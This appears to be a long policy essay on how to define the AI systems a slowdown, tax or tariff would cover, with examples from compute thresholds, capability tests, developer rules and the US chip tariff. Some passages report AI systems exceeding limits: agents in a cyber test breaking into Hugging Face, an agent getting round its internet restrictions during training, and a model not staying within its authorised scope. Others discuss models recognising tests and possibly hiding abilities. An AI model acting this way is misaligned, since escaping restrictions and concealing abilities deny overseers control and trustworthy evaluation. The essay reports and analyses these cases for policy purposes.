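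Image generation can also exceed the threshold when it is part of a large language model. Before 2020, the largest vision models used about as much compute as the largest language models. Epoch AI found that standalone vision models then fell far behind, while the largest language models gained the ability to handle images. The EU threshold therefore covers GPT-4o but, like an LLM-only rule, misses separate image generators that can make the same deepfakes.

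A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If training compute for robot models grew as fast, a successor to Helix would pass the EU threshold about three years after Helix's February 2025 release, and California's after a little over four. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend its threshold as chips and algorithms improve, whereas California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

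If a scale rule did slow the largest models, it would probably have little effect on robots at first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes the link between frontier models and robotics as weak. Robotics companies mostly enlarge their own models with their own data, and the small vision-language models they use already interpret commands and recognise objects well enough. But Epoch AI expects off-the-shelf models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 to be used more in robots' reasoning, so a frontier slowdown could hold robotics back more later.

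### Why training compute is becoming a worse measure

The bigger weakness of a scale rule is that it can miss dangerous models, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in five years, well below both thresholds. Nobody knows whether they will, but Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek has already come close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation.

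A model can also become more capable by doing more computation when somebody uses it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and it does better when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre estimates that a later OpenAI model, o3, used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in one set of puzzles. At the higher figure, answering a thousand questions would take 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the EU's training threshold but would not count towards it.

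Aguirre therefore proposes capping both the computation used to train an AI system, at 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and the speed at which it runs, at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed cap would not restrict robots. Nvidia's Jetson Thor robot computer performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 1/100,000 of the cap.

Distillation creates another gap, because the small model doesn't have to repeat the large one's training. Aguirre would close it by adding the large model's training compute to the small model's total. The total for the model in a Waymo car would then include Gemini's training, so the rule could treat a modest driving model as a frontier model even though it can't write malware or plan an attack.

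Even the total for one model can depend on which computation the law counts. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its main training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on a run that crashed and 10²⁵ on generating artificial training data with another model. The main run alone is below California's threshold, but the three together are above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how officials should treat such cases, and models that keep learning after release. They expect developers to exploit any ambiguity to stay just below the threshold.

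### Capability

A capability rule applies to models based on what they can do, regardless of how they were built. It could cover a biological design tool that contains no LLM and falls far below any compute threshold. Several developers already follow such rules voluntarily.

OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tests its most advanced models for abilities that could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks or the automation of AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without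 human help.

OpenAI first treated a model launch as High in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and described this as a precaution in the model's system card. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, Reuters reported. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

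OpenAI's restriction caused very little collateral slowdown because it covered one dangerous ability in one model. A customer could still ask Astra to write a story or plan a robot's chores, and companies that made robots or image generators didn't have to do anything to comply.

However, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical only after building it. Before then, somebody could have stolen the model or its developers could have lost control of it. Testing can be dangerous as well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

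A model might also behave differently if it can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. A regulator that relied on test results would have to consider whether models hide their abilities when they recognise a test, though the study doesn't show that they do.

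Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability rule can discourage developers from looking for danger. Suppose a developer thinks a new test has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous ability, which would delay a product and cost $500 million. The test then has an expected cost of $100 million, while skipping it costs nothing until something goes wrong. Compulsory tests by outsiders would remove this choice, but the outsiders would need access to the model and have to know what to look for.

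Requiring such tests for every AI product would be wasteful, because a laundry-folding robot can't carry out a cyberattack. A $200,000 assessment would also stop the small image-editing tool, as it did in the earlier example. A regulator could instead use training compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to restrict. That would exempt most robots and image generators, although small biological models would need a lower compute threshold, like the one in Biden's order.

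### Why a law can't just ban the outcome

Campaigners sometimes propose a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction. Such a ban would target the harm itself and spare every warehouse robot, but it fails as a legal definition because nobody can prove that a system meets it until the disaster happens, when it would be too late to enforce the ban. Before then, a developer could always deny that its system could cause extinction.

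A ban meant to prevent extinction has to work before the first violation, so it has to name something officials can observe beforehand. Ordinary law can use vaguer terms because courts can decide after a death whether it was murder or manslaughter, and society survives their mistakes. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and designs its inspections to detect whether that much has gone missing. An AI law could similarly name an ability, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission, and specify the test for it.

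Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the specificity of American AI rules will decide whether they survive in court long enough to reduce the risk. They think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that requiring government approval to release a model would probably be lawful. Congress would have to pass a new law to create that requirement, and the usual procedures for writing detailed rules may be too slow for AI.

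### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, tries to describe dangerous systems by three traits. Autonomy means a system can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, with little human supervision. Generality means it can do many kinds of task, including some its developers never trained it for, and learn new ones. Intelligence means it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three.

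His plan has five tiers, from 0 to 4. A system that is strong in none of the traits needs no approval. With one strong trait, it may need a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) before release. With two, the developer must register its training with the government, and release requires a safety case and independent audits. With all three, the government must approve a safety plan before training begins. Tier 4 covers models that also exceed either of his compute caps. He would prohibit these models until governments agreed to lift the cap.

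The developer of a system strong in all three traits would also face strict liability, which means paying for the harm the system does even if the developer was careful. Developers who showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive would be liable only if they were at fault.

The table applies Aguirre's tests to four products. He lists self-driving cars as strongly autonomous but not general, robots as strongly autonomous, and image generators as not general. The other entries are judgements.

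| Product | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robotaxi** | Strong | Weak | Strong if it drives as well as an expert | 1 or 2 |
| **Household robot trained for a few chores** | Strong | Weak | Weak | 1 |
| **Household robot with a frontier model as its planner** | Strong | Strong | Probably strong | 3 |
| **Image generator** | Weak | Weak | Strong if it draws as well as a professional | 0 or 1 |

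If the robotaxi improved from average to expert driving, it would move from tier 1 to tier 2, and its maker would face more regulation because the car had become safer. Aguirre probably doesn't intend this, since he says elsewhere that self-driving cars should keep their existing regulation without the stricter liability. A lawmaker could fix the problem by limiting tier 2 to general systems.

The plan works better for household robots. A robot that can only fold towels and load a dishwasher would face light rules, while one that plans with a frontier model would fall into the third tier, the strictest short of a ban. That seems reasonable if the planner, like the one in Google's robots, can also write code and search the web. The robot's maker could avoid the third tier by using a narrower planner. Under the strict liability that Aguirre proposes, the maker and the model's supplier could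 each have to pay for all the harm, so both would have a reason to choose the safer design.

An image generator would face almost no restriction, even if people used it for sexual deepfakes. Aguirre wants to deal with those through separate laws that hold developers liable for systems that impersonate people. The traits he uses to sort systems into tiers would also miss a narrow model that designed viruses, so he suggests putting it in a higher tier because of its subject.

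The plan would be hard to put into practice mainly because the traits aren't fixed. Aguirre concedes that greatly improving one of them tends to improve the others, and that a highly capable, general system that only answers questions may be easy to turn into one that acts. A developer could register a passive model, and a customer could then make it autonomous with a short program that feeds its answers back to it as instructions. Aguirre would therefore judge a system by what it can do after modest changes. This is sensible, but it would give regulators much more to test.

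### The developer

A policy can also cover companies instead of models. Illinois's SB 315 sets a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define large frontier developers, the group with the most obligations under that law. A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

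Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on spending. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research towards models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that spent $2 billion on self-driving cars and nothing on general-purpose models would be exempt. The law might cover a company that spent the same amount on general-purpose robots, because "intellectual tasks" could include planning how to clean a kitchen.

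One argument for regulating developers is that some dangers don't come from a single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company could also run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a sound product risky overnight. Regulating developers also reduces the need to decide what counts as a new model, because a company can report on all its work at regular intervals.

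Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than half of the computing power used for research and development at each of the three companies it studied. A rule that counts only the final run would have missed most of that computing power. This is some reason to look beyond individual models, though three companies are a small sample.

A rule that targets developers could treat identical robots differently depending on who made them. If Google and a start-up built the same warehouse robot, the rule would cover only Google's, because Google also develops Gemini. This would hardly matter if the law only required Google to publish a safety plan. If it required a three-month review before every release, Google's robot would arrive three months later than the start-up's, without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The same would be true of an image generator from OpenAI and one from a small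 company. Smaller companies would gain an advantage, whereas the taxes and chip shortages described earlier tend to favour large ones.

Rules against evasion make this problem worse. A developer that spends $1.8 billion could split into two companies that spend $900 million each, which would put both below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. But a law that treated all of Alphabet as one company could also cover Waymo's cars. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting the whole group's spending when deciding whether the law applies, but imposing duties only on its work on general-purpose models.

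A developer rule can also miss dangerous models from smaller companies. There may be only five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States, and much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Robot makers could go on using that computing power. But if models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, regulating a handful of companies would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem and say they have no very good answer.

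Interest in developer rules grew in 2026. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, reported that the U.S. executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to the courts. Any slowdown in image generators or robots would depend on whether the rules covered everything these developers made or only their frontier models.

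### Pacing only the frontier

Some developers called for slower development of frontier AI in 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's report of 15 September.

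OpenAI had already paused some of its own work. *Path to Astra* describes a two-week halt in August to the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

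These pauses combined all three approaches, because one developer restricted its most capable models after seeing what they did. The announcements included no request to stop work on warehouse robots, self-driving cars or standalone image generators. A robot maker might have had to wait for an upgrade if it relied on OpenAI's newest model, but not if it used a small open-weight model.

The pauses were voluntary, however, and OpenAI decided which models they covered and when they ended. It could be this selective because it knew what each of its models was doing. A government that wanted to impose the same pause on every developer would need a definition it could apply without that inside knowledge, and would have to choose among the rules in the table.

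| Product | Scale: more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Capability: a test finds a catastrophic ability | Developer: more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier chatbot** | Covered, but a smaller model with the same abilities may escape | Covered if the test finds the ability in time | Covered |
| **Robotaxi** | Probably not covered, unless the law counts the model that taught it | Not covered | Waymo covered only if the law extends to all of Alphabet's products |
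| **Household robot** | Covered only if it uses a very large model | Covered only if its planner has the ability | Google's may be covered; a small start-up's is not |
| **Image generator** | Not covered unless it is part of a large chatbot | Not covered unless it is part of a dangerous model | OpenAI's may be covered; a small company's is not |

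## Could low-risk uses be exempted?

A government could also keep a broad rule and remove chosen uses from it. Suppose a 25% tax covers all AI chips, and a robot maker buys $1 million of them. With an exemption, the company never owes the $250,000 tax. With a refund, it pays first and gets the money back after showing that the chips went into robots. A lower rate of 5% would cut the bill to $50,000. Lawmakers could instead take robots out of the AI rule entirely and leave them to the officials who already regulate industrial machinery.

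### Sparing business use

In January 2026, Korinek and Lockwood proposed the most carefully argued exemption, which covers AI that businesses use as an input. Their token tax would apply to consumer chatbots but not to AI used in manufacturing or research. A family would pay tax on a robot cleaning service, but a factory would pay no extra tax for owning a robot.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) draws on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. If a government only wants to raise money, it should generally avoid taxes that change how companies produce things. Suppose a warehouse can pack an order with robots for $9 or with people for $10. A 20% tax on the robots raises their cost to $10.80, so the warehouse uses people. The government collects nothing, and each order costs $1 more to pack. A tax on what the shopper buys would have raised money without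 changing how the warehouse packs orders.

The exemption for businesses is meant to end eventually. Korinek and Lockwood describe a hypothetical later stage in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of what they earn. Taxes on human consumption would then miss much of the economy, and the government would have to tax the AI systems' computers and robots directly.

The table applies the first stage of the plan, with an invented tax of 10%.

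| Product | Buyer | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory robot** | Manufacturer | None |
| **Robotaxi ride** | Passenger on a private trip | 10% |
| **Image app** | Hobbyist | 10% |
| **Image app** | Advertising agency | None |
| **Frontier model** | Bank that uses it to write software | None |

Taxing only sales to consumers is a poor way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a frontier developer earned 80% of its revenue from businesses, it would owe an average of 2% of its sales, while an image app that sold only to consumers would owe 10%. Training a frontier model involves no sale to a consumer, so it would be untaxed. But a model that can break into computer networks is just as dangerous when a company rents it as when a student does. Similarly, a coal tax that spared businesses would exempt power stations and fall mostly on people who burn coal at home.

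In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood limit their paper to raising revenue and leave existential risk to other work. They also discuss research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on a different aim, protecting wages. If compensating workers who lose out is difficult, a tax on the machines that replace them can be worthwhile even though it makes production less efficient. Someone with that aim would want to tax factory robots.

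Officials would also have to distinguish consumers from businesses. A freelance illustrator might use the same subscription for a client's poster and her daughter's birthday card. Countries with a value-added tax already deal with this by letting registered businesses reclaim the tax on their purchases, but many very small businesses aren't registered. The United States has no value-added tax, although most states have sales taxes.

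### The American chip tariff

The United States has already tried exempting AI chips from a tariff according to their use. In January 2026, President Trump issued Proclamation 11002, which imposes a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), justifies the tariff on national security grounds, because the country makes only about a tenth of the chips it needs.

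The tariff covers chips in two narrow bands, each defined by both processing performance and memory speed. The first band covers chips that score 14,000 to 17,500 on the performance measure used in the export rules and have a memory speed of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 falls inside it, at about 15,800 and 4,800. Nvidia's newer B200 is not covered because it is more than twice as powerful, which puts it above both bands. The Jetson Thor robot computer is far too slow to be covered.

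Even a chip within a band is exempt if it is for one of seven uses in the United States:

- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- start-ups
- consumer electronics, which here include cars
- civilian industry, including factory robots
- the public sector

The Secretary of Commerce can add other uses that strengthen American supply chains.

Who is exempt depends more on how the exemptions are defined than on what they are called. A data centre qualifies only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so a frontier developer's very large new site is exempt, while a company adding chips to a 20-megawatt centre needs another exemption. It might qualify as a start-up, since the legal definition can include companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. An older, larger company that runs an image generator in a small data centre could have to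 pay.

Few American buyers are in that position. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff targets chips not intended for use in the United States. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) explains that some advanced chips may now go to China, but only if they first pass through the United States and incur the tariff. American customs normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer later exports. The proclamation allows no such refund, because a refund would cancel the tariff on the chips it targets.

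Importers claim an exemption by entering the tariff code for the intended use on their customs form. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's guidance, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, lists the codes but doesn't require a certificate. The proclamation lets the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to require one. The accounting firm EY (2026) advised importers to prepare documents anyway, since the duty depends on how they intend to use the chips. For some other goods whose tariff depends on their use, customs requires proof of the actual use within three years.

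The exemptions have kept the tariff from slowing American AI much. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the data-centre exemption with letting in $143.2 billion of computer processing units almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. The tariff's narrow bands probably also helped, because many of those machines would have contained newer chips that the tariff doesn't cover.

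The data-centre exemption may not survive. The Secretary of Commerce had to update the President on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, so he could decide whether to change the tariff. Nobody outside the government had seen a report by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that in September the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he was planning a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States.

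In late November, Washington had yet to announce rates for the broader tariff, according to Taiwan's cabinet, cited by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. The January tariff and its exemptions therefore appeared to still be in place.

A product that is exempt from one rule can still be subject to another. On 28 October Trump declared that imported robots and industrial machinery also threaten national security. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) explains that he ordered trade negotiations and left tariffs as an option for later. A factory could one day import the chips for its robots duty-free but still pay a tariff on the robots themselves.

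### Leaving products to their own regulators

The EU's AI Act instead leaves cars, trains, ships and aircraft largely to their existing safety laws. The Act imposes duties such as keeping records, managing risks and allowing human oversight on "high-risk" AI systems. AI that keeps a product safe can count as high-risk, which would seem to include the software that brakes a self-driving car, but most of the duties don't apply to these vehicles directly. The European Commission must, however, take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under the existing safety laws.

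A self-driving car in the EU goes through type approval, in which the authorities check a model before its maker can sell it. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles initially capped passenger cars at 1,500 of each type a year. That limit could slow self-driving cars more than an AI tax would, but it addresses the harm that a car is likely to do. Officials who know about brakes and crash tests are also better placed to judge a robotaxi than officials who mostly study chatbots.

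The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, treats machinery similarly. Makers of AI-controlled machines, such as warehouse robots, follow the EU's machinery rules instead of facing the AI Act's high-risk duties directly, so they can deal with one set of safety rules rather than two. The Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and the EU's 2023 machinery law already provides for outside checks on safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning.

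Separate rules for vehicles and machinery don't have to weaken controls on frontier AI. The AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and those duties still apply if a carmaker buys the model. One regulator can check whether a robot will crush somebody's hand, while another checks whether the model inside it could help someone attack a power grid. Acemoglu and Lensman's rule would similarly delay AI only in the most dangerous industries. But neither approach works well if officials put a dangerous use in the wrong sector.

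### Banning an act

Governments can address some harms by banning specific uses of a product rather than the product itself. The Omnibus also prohibits AI-generated sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented, and AI-generated child abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The ban applies to tools made to produce this material and to image generators released without reasonable safeguards against it. Companies that break the AI Act's bans can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

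A tax on all image generation would be much less effective. At one cent per picture, the tax on the estimated three million sexualised images that Grok made in eleven days would have been about $30,000. An abuser who wanted one picture of a classmate would pay a cent, while an architect who generated 10,000 sketches would pay $100. Raising the tax to $1 per picture would cost the architect $10,000 and might still not deter the abuser.

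The ban may lead a cautious company to set its filters so strictly that they refuse medical drawings or ordinary nudes in art, and it makes small developers pay for filters. People who download an image model and run it at home can ignore the ban, though they would probably avoid a tax on online image services too. It is too early to know how much abuse the ban will prevent. But most users of image generators won't notice it, so it targets sexual deepfakes better than any of the taxes.

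A ban on a specific act is harder to use against catastrophe because the punishment would come too late, as it would under a ban on causing human extinction. The police can investigate a deepfake after somebody makes it and still protect other victims. Such bans are therefore most useful where each offence does limited damage and leaves evidence.

### When chips and models change use

A chip bought for one purpose can later be used for another. An H200 that an importer declares for factory robots can train a language model just as well. If each chip costs $30,000, a false declaration on 1,000 of them saves the importer $7.5 million. A chip's use can also change without any deception, as when a robotics company goes bankrupt and sells its servers to an AI laboratory.

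A chip's owner can even change its use without moving it, by renting its computing power to a new customer over the internet. American export officials have started to regulate such rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China. The limit is a total of 12 million on the performance score across all chips, or roughly 760 H200s.

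Models are harder to track than chips because copying one costs almost nothing. A developer could sell a planning model for household robots under an exemption, and a customer could then use it to write malware. An exemption for models would therefore have to depend on what the model can do, or the supplier would have to restrict what customers can ask it to do.

Diesel shows how audits might help with chips. American farmers can buy diesel for their tractors without paying the federal road tax of about 24 cents a gallon. Suppliers dye this fuel red, so an inspector who finds red diesel in a lorry on the highway knows somebody has cheated. The penalty is at least $1,000. Chips have serial numbers, so they wouldn't need dye, and an inspector could visit a factory and count them. A law could also require the owner to pay the tax if a chip's use changed, which would deal with the case of the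 bankrupt robotics company.

Inspectors can reduce the risk of catastrophe without finding every missing chip. If 50 robot companies each secretly rented out 20 chips, they would supply 1,000 in total, or 1% of what a developer with a 100,000-chip data centre already has. Each false claim reduces the revenue from a tax meant to raise money, but inspectors enforcing a policy aimed at frontier training can mostly ignore small false claims and concentrate on buyers of thousands of chips.

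Refunds are easier for the government to enforce than exemptions, because the company has to prove that it qualifies, for example with records of the finished robots that contain its chips, whereas with an exemption officials have to find the companies that cheat. Refunds work best for computers built permanently into a product. They work less well for chips in a data centre, because a company could train a robot model in March, claim its refund, and train a chatbot on the same chips in April. Officials could limit this by paying the refund in yearly instalments, but that would mean more paperwork.

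### Lobbying

Exemptions also give companies something to lobby for. A company planning to buy $10 billion of chips could save $2.5 billion by winning an exemption from a 25% tariff, so it could easily justify spending $20 million on lobbyists. A robot maker that buys $1 million of chips could save only $250,000, which might not pay for one good lobbyist in Washington. Over time, the exemptions are likely to favour the largest users of computing power, including the frontier developers that a policy against catastrophe is meant to slow.

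The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, estimated in June that removing the tariff exemption for data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs, Stan reports. By October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) had doubled the estimated cost to about $180 billion, with the tariff also applying to servers. The association's members would benefit from the exemption, so these figures need independent checking. The tariff could still be expensive, though someone who wants fewer frontier data centres might count some of that cost as success.

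Governments also bargain with exemptions. According to *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026), a lawyer's opinion piece in The Korea Times, Taiwan has an agreement that lets companies building chip factories in the United States import large numbers of chips duty-free. Korean companies that don't invest there could face tariffs of up to 100%. These terms may bring factories to Arizona or Texas, but the exemptions depend on where a company builds, not on whether its chips end up in robots or frontier models.

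On 25 November, the administration proposed new tariffs that again exempted servers, chips and smartphones but not printers or games consoles. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* takes this as further evidence that technology companies get special treatment. There may be better explanations, including the separate chip tariff, but anyone trying to slow dangerous AI would be unlikely to exempt servers and chips.

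A short, specific list of exempt uses would leave less room for lobbying. "Computers permanently installed in civilian robots" is harder to interpret broadly than "uses that strengthen the supply chain", which lets the Secretary of Commerce exempt almost anything. Congress could also make every exemption expire after three years and require the government to publish who used it and how much they saved. Companies would still lobby for renewal, but their opponents would know how much the exemption had cost.

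A narrow list of exemptions can't include products that don't exist yet, so a new kind of farm robot might be taxed at the full rate for years because it didn't fit any category. Lower rates for some products lead to similar arguments about which ones qualify. In 1991 a British tribunal had to decide whether Jaffa Cakes were cakes, which had no value-added tax, or chocolate-covered biscuits, which did. It decided they were cakes. There could be a similar but longer dispute over whether a talking household robot is a robot or a chatbot.

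### Who can afford to prove it?

Small buyers would find the paperwork for an exemption hardest to afford, as with the $200,000 safety assessment in the earlier example. Suppose a lawyer and an accountant charge $20,000 to document how a company uses its chips, however many it has, and the exemption saves $7,500 a chip. A company buying two chips would spend $20,000 to save $15,000.

| Buyer | Chips | Tax avoided | Gain after paperwork |
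|---|---|---|---|
| **University robotics group** | 2 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |
| **Robot start-up** | 20 | $150,000 | $130,000 |
| **Frontier developer** | 100,000 | $750 million | $749.98 million |

The university group would be better off paying the tax, though its work is the kind the exemption is supposed to protect. Refunds could make things harder for the start-up. If it waited a year for its $150,000 and had to borrow that amount at 15%, it would pay $22,500 in interest, on top of the paperwork. A large company could borrow more cheaply or wait without borrowing.

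Faivre and Cen are more optimistic about taxes. They argue that small companies already keep accounts and file tax returns, so they can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring the compliance team that a special AI regulation might require. This is probably true of a tax on revenue, but less true of an exemption based on use. Ordinary accounts record what a company paid for a chip, but not whether it used the chip to train a robot or a chatbot.

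The government could avoid most of this by exempting each buyer's first 50 chips a year from the tax, whatever their use. The university and the start-up would owe nothing and need no lawyer. A frontier developer would save $375,000 on a bill of $750 million, which would hardly affect its plans. As with a spending threshold, officials would have to count companies under common control as one buyer. Cloud companies would also need a way to pass the allowance on to their customers, since many small robot and image companies rent chips rather than buy them.
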